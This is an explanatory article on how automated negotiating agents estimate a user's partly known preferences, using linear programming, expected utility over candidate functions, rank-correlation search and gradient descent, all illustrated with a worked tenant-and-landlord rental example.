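# Software agents negotiating for users whose preferences are only partly known

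## The user, the agent, the opponent and what the agent does not know

A negotiating agent is a computer program that bargains for a person or organisation, called the user. It exchanges offers with another party, which may be a person or a second program, and tries to reach an agreement that suits the user. The other party is called the opponent, even when relations are friendly. Researchers have proposed such agents for buying software online, sharing out computing resources and trading electricity between neighbouring households.

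An agent needs to know what the user wants to bargain well, but it seldom gets a complete account. The user may have ranked a handful of possible deals, answered a few questions or typed a paragraph of instructions. The agent has to use this information to build a user model, an estimate of how much the user would value each deal, which then guides its bargaining. If the estimate is wrong, even a skilful agent can end up bargaining for a deal the user does not want.

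### A flat with eighteen possible contracts

A tenant might send an agent to negotiate with a landlord over the monthly rent, the length of the lease and the move-in date. Each of these points is called an issue, and each issue has a set of possible values. *Using the Genius Framework for Running Autonomous Negotiating Parties* (Baarslag, Pasman and colleagues, 2019), the manual of a platform for simulating negotiations, defines a bid as a choice of one value for every issue, so a bid is always a complete contract. With three possible rents, three lease lengths and two move-in dates, there are 18 possible bids (3 × 3 × 2).

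The agent and its opponent negotiate using the alternating-offers protocol. One side proposes a bid, and the other can accept it, walk away, or make a different bid, which passes the turn back. Researchers set a deadline in rounds or seconds, and it pushes both sides to concede as it approaches. If neither side accepts a bid by then, there is no agreement.

The tenant's preferences take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every bid a number from 0 to 1. The commonest kind is linear additive. Each value of an issue has a score, each issue has a weight, the weights sum to 1, and the utility of a bid *b* is the weighted sum

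U(b) = w₁s₁(b₁) + w₂s₂(b₂) + … + wₙsₙ(bₙ).

These are the tenant's weights and scores:

| Issue | Weight | Scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | 0.45 | 900 = 1; 1000 = 0.6; 1100 = 0 |
| Lease | 0.35 | 12 months = 1; 24 months = 0.4; 6 months = 0 |
| Move-in | 0.20 | 1 March = 1; 1 April = 0 |

Three bids, worked in full:

- 1000, 12 months, 1 March: 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.27 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.82
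- 900, 24 months, 1 April: 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.45 + 0.14 + 0 = 0.59
- 1000, 6 months, 1 March: 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0 + 0.20 × 1 = 0.27 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.47

The tenant can also rent elsewhere. The utility of ending without agreement is her reservation value, here 0.5, and the agent should accept nothing below it. The 0.59 contract is therefore worth signing and the 0.47 contract is not, although it has the earlier date and only a slightly higher rent. The same sum for all eighteen bids gives this table, in which exactly half the contracts beat the reservation value:

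| Rent | 12 months, March | 12 months, April | 24 months, March | 24 months, April | 6 months, March | 6 months, April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 1000 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| 1100 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The agent sees none of these numbers except the reservation value. Simulated experiments work the same way. The Genius platform starts from a full utility function, hides it from the agent, and gives the agent only a ranking of some of the bids. It then uses the hidden function to score any deal the agent reaches.

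The additive form also cannot represent some people's preferences. It gives the 24-month lease the same score at every rent, so it cannot describe a tenant who would sign for two years only if the flat were cheap. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) remark in *The current state of automated negotiation theory* that such simplifying assumptions reduce computation but nearly always make a model less expressive.

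### Better, and by how much

A tenant who says "I would rather have the March contract at 1000 than the April one" has given ordinal information, meaning which bid is better. Cardinal information also includes how much better it is. An order over all eighteen bids would be enough if the agent could simply pick one, but a negotiating agent also needs cardinal information to decide when a better bid is worth the risk of rejection.

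Suppose the landlord has offered 900, 24 months, 1 April (worth 0.59 to the tenant), and one turn remains. The agent can accept, or it can refuse and propose 1000, 12 months, 1 March (0.82), which the landlord will accept with probability one half. Ending without a deal is worth 0.5, so refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.66, and the agent should refuse. Now suppose the counter-offer is the same contract but starts on 1 April (0.62). Refusing is then worth only 0.56, and the agent should accept the landlord's offer. The tenant prefers the counter-offer to the landlord's offer in both cases, so the agent can't choose correctly from the ranking alone. This is why so much work goes into turning rankings into numbers.

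### Two things the agent does not know

Baarslag and Gerding, in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, describe an agent whose user is "unwilling or unable to fully specify their preferences". The agent does not know whether the opponent would accept each possible offer, so it estimates this with an opponent model. It also does not know how much each offer is worth to its own user, which it estimates with a user model.

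The agent learns more about the landlord in every round of bargaining, because a refusal or counter-offer shows something about what he will accept. It learns nothing from him about what the tenant wants in a lease. Refusals let the agent adjust when its model of the landlord is wrong, but when its model of the tenant is wrong, the landlord may accept its offers and the mistake comes to light only when she reads the contract. Only the tenant can correct that model, so the agent has to interrupt her to ask.

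Most research on automated negotiation has focused on the opponent and assumed that the user's preferences are known. *Acquiring user tradeoff strategies and preferences for negotiating agents* (Luo, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) criticized the field for concentrating almost exclusively on efficient algorithms and leaving open how an agent learns its owner's preferences. More than ten years later, *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) still described the vast majority of agents as treating the user model as given and fully specified. Vente and colleagues write that offer-based models usually assume preferences are static and completely known before bargaining starts.

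Researchers probably assumed that an agent knows its user's preferences for two mundane reasons. An opponent has a motive to hide what it wants, while a user and her agent are on the same side, so guessing the opponent's preferences looked like the hard part. A researcher who compares two bidding strategies also needs a utility function to score the results, and the easiest thing is to give the agents that same function. The assumption does no harm in a study of bidding tactics, but it becomes a problem when somebody wants to use the agent.

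### Why the user cannot just hand the numbers over

One obstacle is the number of possible bids. Eighteen are manageable, but ten issues with five values each make 9,765,625, and nobody will rate those one by one. The linear additive form requires far fewer numbers. If the best and worst value of each issue are clear, the tenant's function has only four free numbers: two weights (the third follows from them) and the scores of the middle rent and the middle lease. The ten-issue case has thirty-nine.

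People do not usually know their own utilities as numbers. The textbook way to elicit them is the standard gamble. To find the utility of the contract at 1000 for 12 months from 1 March, an interviewer offers the tenant a choice between that contract for certain and a lottery that gives the best contract with probability *p* and the worst with probability 1 − *p*. The interviewer varies *p* until she no longer cares which she gets, and that *p* is the utility. For this tenant it should be 0.82, but she probably could not tell a probability of 0.82 from one of 0.75.

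*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) reports that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, that people need training before they can answer, and that a significant share of them contradict themselves even then. The order in which the interviewer tries the values of *p* affects the final number. Answers are least reliable near the point of indifference, which is the point the interview is meant to find. Fatigue is also a problem because each outcome takes a series of questions, and few people would use a tool that opens with an interview of several hours.

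Luo and colleagues argue that the form of the question can also cause difficulty. Someone looking for a room cannot easily say how good a given rent is, because that depends on the distance, the size and the internet connection. She can much more easily say which combination of rent and distance she prefers. If they are right, a questionnaire that asks for one score per value will collect answers the user makes up on the spot.

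### The value of a bid when its utility is uncertain

The agent's user model leaves several utility functions possible. One way to handle this is to give each candidate function a probability and average over them. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, sets out the calculation for any system that decides on a user's behalf. A decision's expected utility is already an average over its possible outcomes. When the utilities are uncertain too, the system also averages that expected utility over the candidate functions.

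In a negotiation the decision is a plan π, an ordered list of bids to propose. Write α(b) for the probability that the opponent accepts bid *b*. The plan ends in agreement on its *k*-th bid if the opponent refuses all the earlier ones and accepts that one, so the probability of each agreement is a product of α's and (1 − α)'s. Baarslag and Kaisers then define the expected expected utility of the plan as

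EEU(π) = Σ_b P(agreement on b | π) · E[u(b)],

where E[u(b)] is the mean utility of *b* under the user model. They count a failed negotiation as zero. With a reservation value *r*, one adds P(no agreement) · r. The formula needs nothing about the user except those means, because expected utility is linear in the utilities. For a single bid that is certain to go through, the expected expected utility is simply E[u(b)].

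Suppose the tenant's agent considers two candidate sets of weights, each with probability one half. The first is the true set. The second swaps the weights of rent and move-in date, so that rent has weight 0.20, lease 0.35 and date 0.45.

| Bid | True weights | Swapped weights | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1000, 12 months, 1 March | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| 900, 24 months, 1 April | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.465 |
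| 1000, 6 months, 1 March | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Given these means, the agent would turn down the 900 contract, which the tenant should take, and sign the six-month one, which is worse for her than walking away. The means also lead it to choose the worse of two plans. Suppose it opens with the first bid, which the landlord accepts with probability 0.3, and keeps one of the other two contracts in reserve. He would accept either of those with probability 0.5. With the six-month contract in reserve, the expected expected utility is 0.3 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.5, or about 0.62. With the 900 contract it is about 0.60, so the agent keeps the six-month one in reserve. By the tenant's real utilities, however, the plan with the six-month contract is worth about 0.59 and the plan with the 900 contract about 0.63. The agent maximised correctly, but expected expected utility is calculated from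 the agent's beliefs about the user, and those beliefs were inaccurate.

The name comes from Boutilier (2003), who also warned that decisions made this way are sensitive to exactly how one represents the utility function. Doubling a utility function, including its reservation value, does not change the preferences it describes. Vente and colleagues give an example with a factor of ten, in which the two agents make the same decisions. But if we double the first candidate in the rental example and leave the second alone, the means become 0.76 for the 900 contract and 0.755 for the six-month one, which reverses their ranking. The usual practice of scaling every candidate to run from 0 to 1 avoids this problem by assuming that the distance between the best and the worst contract matters equally whichever candidate is true. That assumption may be reasonable for a flat. Boutilier suggested in a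 footnote that readers who are worried by it could think of utility as expected money instead.

### Where the problem came from

Negotiation research borrowed the idea of treating the user's utility as a random quantity from medical decision-making. Chajewska and colleagues wanted to advise pregnant women on prenatal tests, where the right choice depends heavily on how the patient regards a miscarriage or a child with Down's syndrome. Their program starts with the distribution of utility functions among earlier patients. It finds the strategy that is best on average, estimates how much the patient could expect to lose by following it, and asks another question only while that expected loss is above a set threshold.

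The test used 51 utility functions from women in an earlier study and a model with 108 outcomes. At the looser of two thresholds, the program needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04. The largest single loss was 0.28, on a scale where the best and worst outcomes differ by 1. The result suggests that a system may need to know little about a user's preferences to choose well, but 51 people are a small sample for building a prior, and the averages hide a few patients who were served badly.

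Boutilier modeled the questioning as a sequence of choices in which the hidden state is the user's utility function and each question carries a penalty. He objected that a program that looks only one question ahead may never ask anything if no single answer would change its decision. He assumed that the utility function stays the same throughout.

An early application to negotiation is *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2012), which dates from 2003. In it, a program that allocates a data centre's computing resources questions the programs that compete for them. There was no human user, and the utilities were uncertain because computing even one point on a utility curve could take a long simulation. With no trustworthy prior to average over, the method minimises the maximum regret. For each choice, it finds the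 feasible utility function under which some alternative beats that choice by the most, then takes the choice for which that margin is smallest. Between the tenant's last two bids, the maximum regret is 0.23 for the 900 contract and 0.12 for the six-month lease, so this rule also picks the six-month lease. The rule needs no probabilities, but it does need the candidate utility functions to share a common scale. Doubling the first candidate raises the 0.12 to 0.24 and reverses the choice here as well.

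Luo, Jennings and Shadbolt asked human users, in this case people renting rooms, for their trade-offs directly. For example, a tenant might accept at most a week's commitment at £325 a month, but six months at £265 and a year at £250. An exhaustive interview was too much work for people. In *Knowledge-based acquisition of tradeoff preferences of negotiating agents* (2003), they reduced the work by using general knowledge about how such trade-offs tend to look, and conceded that the result might not capture a user's preferences exactly. Their 2006 method proposes a default trade-off curve and lets the user drag it into shape.

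Forty people, mostly students, tried it. After choosing which attributes to trade off, they needed about fifteen interactions on average to settle the curve and their preferences along it. Rating every pairing of eleven rents with eleven distances would have taken 121. The accuracy of the curves is less certain, because Luo and colleagues argued that no objective measure existed and counted a result as accurate when the user was satisfied with it.

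None of this early work combined uncertainty about a human user's preferences and uncertainty about an opponent in one calculation. The prenatal patients faced chance rather than an opponent, and the tenants stated their trade-offs with no landlord present. Baarslag and Gerding accounted for both uncertainties in an agent that, at each turn, can make an offer, accept one, end the negotiation, or ask the user about their preferences.

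## Recovering a utility function from a partial ranking by linear programming

An agent needs a first estimate of the user's utilities before it can judge whether a question is worth asking, and often its only evidence is a short ranking of bids. Suppose the tenant looks at five contracts and puts them in this order, best first:

1. 900, 12 months, 1 April
2. 900, 24 months, 1 March
3. 1000, 12 months, 1 April
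4. 1100, 12 months, 1 March
5. 1000, 24 months, 1 April

The user's ranking leaves out thirteen of the eighteen contracts, but the agent needs a utility for all eighteen. The classic approach turns each comparison between two ranked contracts into an inequality, then uses linear programming to look for utilities that satisfy all the inequalities.

### From comparisons to inequalities

The agent knows neither the weights nor the scores in the tenant's weighted sum. Products of unknowns are awkward to solve for, so the agent treats each product as a single unknown. For example, φ(1000) is the weight of the rent times the score of a rent of 1000, which for this tenant is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The utility of a contract is then a plain sum of three φ's.

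Assume the agent knows how the tenant orders the values within each issue. It can set φ to 0 for the worst ones (a rent of 1100, a six-month lease, an April start) and give the best contract a utility of 1, so that φ(900) + φ(12) + φ(March) = 1. Those three φ's are also the weights of the three issues. Each pair of neighbours in the ranking now gives one inequality:

1. φ(900) + φ(12) ≥ φ(900) + φ(24) + φ(March)
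2. φ(900) + φ(24) + φ(March) ≥ φ(1000) + φ(12)
3. φ(1000) + φ(12) ≥ φ(12) + φ(March)
4. φ(12) + φ(March) ≥ φ(1000) + φ(24)

In the first inequality φ(900) cancels, which leaves φ(12) − φ(24) ≥ φ(March). The tenant therefore gains at least as much from a 12-month lease instead of a 24-month one as from moving in a month earlier. She made this comparison for a flat at 900, but if her utility is additive, it also holds at 1000 and 1100. The agent can thus use a short ranking to infer some of her preferences about contracts she has never looked at.

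A linear program is an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns, and ordinary software solves large ones quickly. Since people make mistakes, the inequalities may have no common solution. The usual remedy is to add a separate slack variable z ≥ 0 to the left side of each inequality, measuring how far the scores fall short of that comparison. Solving the program then gives the scores with the smallest total slack. If the total is zero, the scores agree with the whole ranking.

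Srinivasan and Shocker (1973), in *Estimating the Weights for Multiple Attributes in a Composite Criterion*, used linear programming in this way to estimate the weight a judge gave to each attribute of the options he compared. One application was a composite measure of managerial success. The basic method treated the attribute scores as known and estimated only the weights, but they also extended it to the additive model.

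Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos (1982), in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making*, estimated the scores as well, from a ranking of some of the options. Their method, UTA (for *utilités additives*), also handles issues such as rent that can take any value in a range. It estimates φ at a few breakpoints in the range and draws straight lines between them. If φ is 0.45 at a breakpoint of 900 and 0.27 at the next breakpoint, 1000, a rent of 950 gets the midpoint, 0.36.

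UTA differs from the program above in two ways. It gives each bid two error terms, one for overestimating its utility and one for underestimating it; *Preference Disaggregation Analysis with Criteria Selection in a Regularization Framework* (2025) credits these terms to Siskos. It also requires the better bid's utility to be higher by at least a small margin ε, because otherwise a function that gave both bids the same utility would count as consistent with the ranking. Roszkowska (2016) applied UTA to scoring negotiation offers, and *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) starts from the same piecewise linear function.

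### A linear program inside a negotiating agent

Tsimpoukis, Baarslag and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Negotiations under User Preference Uncertainty*, built this kind of estimation into a negotiating agent. They objected that UTA needs a complete ranking of whichever bids the user has looked at. Their program accepts any collection of partial orders, so a tenant could compare two contracts in the morning and two others in the evening without ever connecting the pairs. (Their own experiment still used a single ranking.) For a set of comparisons "*o* is at least as good as *o′*", the program is:

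- minimise the sum of all z(o, o′)
- subject to z(o, o′) + U(o) − U(o′) ≥ 0 and z(o, o′) ≥ 0 for every comparison
- φ ≥ 0 for every value of every issue
- U(ω*) = 1, where ω* is the user's favourite bid

The user has to name the favourite bid separately. Without the last constraint, the program could satisfy all the comparisons by setting every φ to 0.

The last constraint doesn't rule out a second trivial solution. In the rental example, the program could give every rent, every lease length and both dates a φ of one third. Every contract then has utility 1, so every difference is 0 and the total slack is 0. This flat function is optimal for any ranking, even a self-contradictory one. The minimum of the program as printed is therefore always zero, although Tsimpoukis and colleagues say that a positive slack exposes a mistake by the user. Fixing the worst values at 0 and requiring a margin,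 as UTA does, would solve the problem. Tsimpoukis and colleagues still got accurate estimates, so their solver evidently didn't return the flat function, perhaps because of how it chose among the optimal solutions.

The test case is a fictitious energy cooperative whose members trade electricity. Two members negotiate the type of energy and how much one sells to the other in each time period, from −3 to +3 kWh. The smaller version has two periods and 147 possible bids, and the larger has four periods and 7,203. (By these totals, the larger version is 49 times bigger, not 5,000 times as stated in the text.) The simulation ranked a sample of bids by a hidden additive utility function, and the linear program estimated that function from the ranking. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

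The main yardstick was Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimated and true functions put all bids in the same order.

| What the agent had | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Scores within each issue, but no comparisons (five issues, equal weights assumed) | Correlations above 0.7 |
| About 50 ranked bids | Rank correlation close to 1 |
| About 150 ranked bids | All accuracy measures have levelled off |
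| A complete ranking | Rank correlation of 1, but utilities not necessarily exact |

Tsimpoukis and colleagues summarise this as high accuracy from less than 1% of a full ranking. That is true of the larger domain, where 50 bids are 0.7% of the total, but in the smaller one they are about a third. The program has to estimate only a small number of scores. If the energy type has three values, as the totals imply, there are 17 scores in the smaller domain and 31 in the larger, so the number of unknowns less than doubles while the number of bids grows 49-fold. The first row of the table shows that correlation is a lenient measure, since an agent can get above 0.7 without knowing which issues matter most.

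The benchmark was a simple scoring rule. With *d* ranked bids, every value in the top bid gets *d* − 1 points, every value in the next gets *d* − 2, and so on down to 0. On the tenant's ranking, April gets 6 points in total and March gets 4, so the agent would wrongly conclude that she prefers to move in later, when the April contracts on her list score well because of their good rents and leases.

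To see how estimation errors affect bargaining, the experimenters had an agent concede over 180 rounds to an opponent that never accepts, and compared the utilities it aimed for with those it would have aimed for under the true function. With 50 ranked bids, the differences added up to 0.120 for the linear program and 2.564 for the benchmark, or about 0.0007 and 0.014 per round. The linear program is clearly better, but the test gives only indirect evidence about the quality of deals because no agreements were reached. The simulated users also made no mistakes and had exactly the kind of utility function that the program is designed to recover, and a real user might not be willing to rank 50 energy contracts.

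### Two functions that fit the same ranking

The tenant's ranking of five contracts fits many utility functions besides her true one. In one of them, which gives more weight to the rent, φ is 0.60 for a rent of 900, 0.20 for 1000, 0.30 for 12 months, 0.10 for 24 months, 0.10 for March and 0 for everything else.

| Contract | True function | Rent-heavy function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900, 12 months, April | 0.80 | 0.90 |
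| 900, 24 months, March | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1000, 12 months, April | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1100, 12 months, March | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 1000, 24 months, April | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 900, 6 months, April (not ranked) | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Both functions put the five ranked contracts in the tenant's order with no slack, so they are equally good solutions to the linear program. The tenant never compared the six-month contract at 900 with the 12-month contract at 1100, and the two functions rank them in opposite orders. Because her reservation value is 0.5, an agent with the rent-heavy function would wrongly sign the six-month contract and wrongly turn down the 12-month one.

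Functions that fit the ranking can differ even more than these two. If each contract must beat the next by at least 0.01, the weight of the rent can be anything from 0.04 to 0.98. One variant of UTA chooses the function that maximizes the smallest gap between neighbours in the ranking. Here that function sets φ to 2/3 for a rent of 900, 1/6 for 1000 and 1/3 for 12 months, with 0 for everything else. It separates the five contracts clearly, but it implies that the tenant doesn't care when she moves in, although the date has a fifth of the weight in her true function.

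Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, considered it arbitrary to choose a single function and proposed keeping every function that fits the user's comparisons. For two options A and B, their method finds the smallest and largest values of U(A) − U(B) over these functions. If the smallest value is at least 0, A is certainly at least as good as B. If only the largest value is at least 0, A is possibly at least as good as B. They also dropped the requirement of a complete ranking, fourteen years before the energy experiment.

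The eighteen rental contracts form 153 pairs. In 90 of them, one contract is at least as good as the other on every issue, so the agent needs no ranking to order them. The tenant's ranking settles another 26. She compared six of these herself, and the other twenty follow from the additive form. The remaining 37 are unsettled. An agent could safely use the 116 settled pairs to choose which of two contracts to propose first.

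To decide whether to accept an offer, though, the agent needs utilities, and these are much less certain. The contract at 900 for 24 months from April has a true utility of 0.59, but the five-contract ranking is consistent with any value from about 0.33 to 1. If the tenant ranked all eighteen contracts, the order of every pair would be known, but the utility could still be anywhere from about 0.50 to 0.67.

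### Answers that narrow the range

More comparisons don't always help. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) studied linear functions with *m* unknown weights and known scores. They distinguished predicting which of two new options a person will prefer from recovering the weights. If the answers contain no errors, randomly drawn pairs are enough for prediction, and the number of answers needed grows roughly in proportion to *m* and to the inverse of the tolerated prediction error rate.

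No such guarantee holds for the weights, even with unlimited error-free answers. In the counterexample, one option in every pair is better on every attribute. Everyone answers such questions the same way whatever their weights, so the answers contain no information about the weights. The 90 rental pairs that need no ranking are all of this kind.

A learner who can choose the questions does far better. Ge and colleagues describe a binary search that takes the weights one at a time and asks about pairs of options chosen so that each answer roughly halves the remaining range. It needs on the order of *m* log(√*m*/ε) answers to get within ε of the true weights. But the search must be able to invent options with whatever differences it requires. A landlord with three rents and two dates doesn't offer enough distinct contracts for that, which is why even a complete ranking leaves the tenant's utilities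 uncertain.

The agent can also ask about differences. *Estimation of Attribute Weights from Preference Comparisons* recommends comparing pairs of pairs as well as single options. The agent could ask the tenant whether a rent cut from 1100 to 1000 is worth more to her than one from 1000 to 900. It is under her true function (0.27 against 0.18) but not under the rent-heavy function (0.20 against 0.40), so her answer would rule out the rent-heavy function. The answer is also easy to use because it adds one more linear inequality, φ(1000) ≥ φ(900) − φ(1000). Greco and colleagues also allow such statements.

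A matching question asks for a number. For example, the agent could ask the tenant what rent would make an April start as good as a March start at 1100, with the lease unchanged. If her scores are linear between the rents, her answer is about 1026. This gives the agent an equation, φ(March) = 0.74 × φ(1000), instead of an inequality. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, note that infinitely many additive models usually fit a set of example preferences. They prove that a finite number of matching questions is enough to identify two people's value functions at once, even if nobody records who gave which answer.

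Their proof assumes exact answers, known breakpoints and issues that vary continuously. A matching question asks the user to find a point of indifference, and Chajewska, Koller and Parr reported that people's answers are least reliable there. The agent has to choose between easy questions that leave wide ranges and hard questions whose answers it can't fully trust.

### Mistaken rankings and preferences that are not additive

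Suppose the tenant swaps the top two contracts by mistake, which is understandable when their utilities are 0.80 and 0.79. The first inequality reverses to φ(March) ≥ φ(12) − φ(24). Many additive functions fit the new ranking exactly, so the slack stays at zero and the agent cannot detect the mistake. The agent also applies the mistaken preference to contracts with rents of 1000 and 1100. A linear program can reveal a mistake only if it conflicts with another constraint, for instance if she ranks a contract above an identical but cheaper one.

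Greco and colleagues list three possible causes when a user's statements clash: the preferences don't fit the additive form, the user made an error, or the preferences are unstable or depend on something outside the model. Tsimpoukis and colleagues mention only user error, saying that at least one of the user's judgments must be wrong.

The tenant who would take a two-year lease only if the flat were cheap prefers 24 months to 12 at a rent of 900, because she wants to lock in the rent, and 12 months to 24 at 1100. In an additive function the rent cancels from both comparisons, leaving φ(24) ≥ φ(12) and φ(12) ≥ φ(24). Without a margin, the program satisfies both with no slack by giving the two lease lengths equal value, so the agent wrongly concludes that she is indifferent between them. With a margin of ε, the total slack is at least 2ε, so the agent can detect that the additive function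 doesn't fit her statements.

Greco and colleagues suggest that the modeller then accept the imperfect function, look for others that fit almost as well, add breakpoints, or ask the user to revise the ranking. For the revision, they give a second program that finds the smallest set of comparisons to delete so that the rest are compatible. Each comparison has a variable that equals 1 if it is deleted and 0 if it is kept, and the program minimises the number of 1s. In their invented example, a chief executive ranking candidates for a sales post learns that two of his judgments are incompatible and withdraws the one about a candidate he never interviewed. There may be several smallest sets, so the user still has to decide which comparisons to give up.

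If the user has made many comparisons, correct answers can outweigh a few wrong ones. In a companion paper, *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences* (1973), Srinivasan and Shocker report satisfactory results in simulations even when about 20 percent of the comparisons were wrong. But they assumed a different kind of preference, in which people prefer options closer to an ideal point. The result also gives little reason to expect similar tolerance of errors when an agent has only four comparisons, because one wrong answer is a quarter of its evidence.

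If a user's preferences are not additive, a richer model is needed. *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) extends an additive function with terms for pairs of criteria that reinforce or weaken each other. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, work with utility graphs, which link the issues that affect one another. They use the graph's structure to search very large sets of possible agreements, and test both questions that ask for a bid's value and questions that compare two bids.

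A richer model requires more answers from the user. To describe the tenant who wants to lock in a low rent, the agent would replace the separate scores for rent and lease with one score for each of the nine combinations of the two. Her stated preference, at a rent of 900, for a 12-month lease starting in April over a 24-month lease starting in March would then apply only to that rent, and the agent would have to ask again about 1000 and 1100.

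## Estimating the user's utilities by search, statistics and Gaussian processes

Programmers of negotiating agents have also estimated utilities by counting, evolutionary search and gradient descent. Several of these methods appeared in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament that began in 2010. Its main league in 2019 ran on the Genius platform, which gives the agent a ranking of bids drawn at random from all possible bids. Genius also supplies recommended utilities for the best and worst bids in the ranking, which place its two ends on the scale from 0 to 1.

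Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Main Results of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2019*, name the methods of three leading agents. AgentGG used statistical frequency modelling, SAGA used a genetic algorithm with Spearman's rank correlation, and winkyAgent used batch gradient descent. The paper doesn't describe the code in detail, but the tenant's ranking of five contracts can show how a simple version of each method behaves.

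### Counting where each value appears

A counting method uses a single ranked list of bids. The agent gives each bid points for its position, starting from 0 for the worst, and credits those points to every value in the bid. Each value's score is the average of its points, and the agent estimates an issue's weight from the gap between the highest and lowest scores within it.

| Value | Average over all 18 contracts | Average over the five ranked contracts |
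| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| 1000 | 9.3 | 1.0 |
| 1100 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| 24 months | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 5.5 | no data |
| 1 March | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 April | 6.6 | 2.0 |

If the tenant ranked all eighteen contracts, this crude method would estimate her weights to within 0.01. The gaps would be 9.2 for rent, 6.8 for lease and 3.9 for date, which scale to weights of 0.46, 0.34 and 0.20. Her true weights are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The method works here because every rent appears with every combination of lease and date, so the effects of the other issues average out.

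A large random sample has roughly the same property, but five contracts are too few. The agent would infer from them that the tenant doesn't care about the date and that a rent of 1000 is no better than 1100. It would have no score for a six-month lease. Averaging is still better than the benchmark rule of Tsimpoukis and colleagues, which adds up the points and so favours April because that date appears more often.

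How well counting works therefore depends heavily on how the ranked bids were chosen. In a random sample, only a value's position in the ranking is informative, because its frequency doesn't depend on the user's preferences. If the tenant had picked the contracts herself, she would probably have listed ones she liked, so the frequencies would be informative and the average positions could mislead. Genius estimates utilities with a simple counting heuristic unless the programmer replaces it, and Baarslag and colleagues warn in the manual that this heuristic "does not perform very well".

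### Searching for the highest rank correlation

A genetic algorithm starts with a population of randomly generated utility functions, each a full set of weights and scores. It ranks the user's bids with each function and measures how closely the result matches the user's own ranking. It keeps the functions that match best, combines parts of them to make new candidates, and changes a few numbers at random. It repeats this for a set number of generations and returns the best function it has found.

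SAGA measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* bids without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between the position of bid *i* in the user's ranking and its position in the candidate's. Take the candidate from the first example of uncertain utilities, which swaps the weights of rent and date. It puts the tenant's five contracts in the order 4, 2, 1, 3, 5. The differences in position are 2, 0, 1, 3 and 0, their squares add up to 14, and ρ is 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. The search would soon discard this candidate.

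With five bids, ρ can only change in steps of 0.1. Small changes to the weights usually don't change ρ, so there is no slope to follow, which is why programmers use random search. The search also can't improve on a function once it reaches ρ = 1. The tenant's true function and the rent-heavy function from the linear programming example both score 1, so the search returns whichever it reaches first.

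The correlation weights every position equally, so swapping the two worst bids lowers it as much as swapping the two best, although the agent will mostly bargain over good bids. If the ranked bids are a random sample, ρ on the sample is at least a reasonable estimate of ρ on all bids. A high ρ on a list of the user's favourites would be little evidence that the other bids are ranked correctly. The measure also requires a single connected list, so it can't directly use two pairs that the tenant compared on separate occasions.

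Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis (2020), in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues*, used the same target but searched with a firefly algorithm, in which candidates with a lower correlation move towards those with a higher one, with some random movement added. They report that it did better than a genetic algorithm in preliminary analyses, but give no figures. They tested it on eight negotiation domains with two preference profiles each, with either 5% or 10% of the bids ranked.

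When the ranking doubled in length, the share of bids in the correct order rose in all sixteen cases. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 with the shorter rankings and from 0.70 to 0.90 with the longer ones. (The text gives the lowest value as 0.67, but the results table shows 0.63.) But the error in the utilities themselves also rose in thirteen of the sixteen cases. The search scores candidates by Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the bids, so it does not favour utilities of the right size.

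The search itself may also have performed poorly. One domain has 15,625 bids, so a 5% sample contains 781. The ranking came from an additive function, so a perfect correlation was possible, and a function that ordered those 781 bids correctly would almost certainly have ordered the others well too. The measured accuracies were only 0.74 and 0.78. Twenty candidates over 200 generations were probably too few to fit about thirty scores well. A linear program can find an exact fit to such a ranking directly.

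### Gradient descent on pairs of bids

Gradient descent needs a measure of error that changes smoothly with the scores. Aydoğan and colleagues don't specify winkyAgent's, but a common choice for rankings is the logistic loss. For every pair in which the user prefers *b* to *b′*, the loss is

log(1 + exp(−(U(b) − U(b′)))).

The loss for a comparison is small when the estimate puts the preferred option, *b*, well ahead and grows when it puts *b* behind. The agent adds up the losses, calculates how changing each score would affect the total, adjusts all the scores slightly to lower it, and repeats. "Batch" means that each step uses all the comparisons at once.

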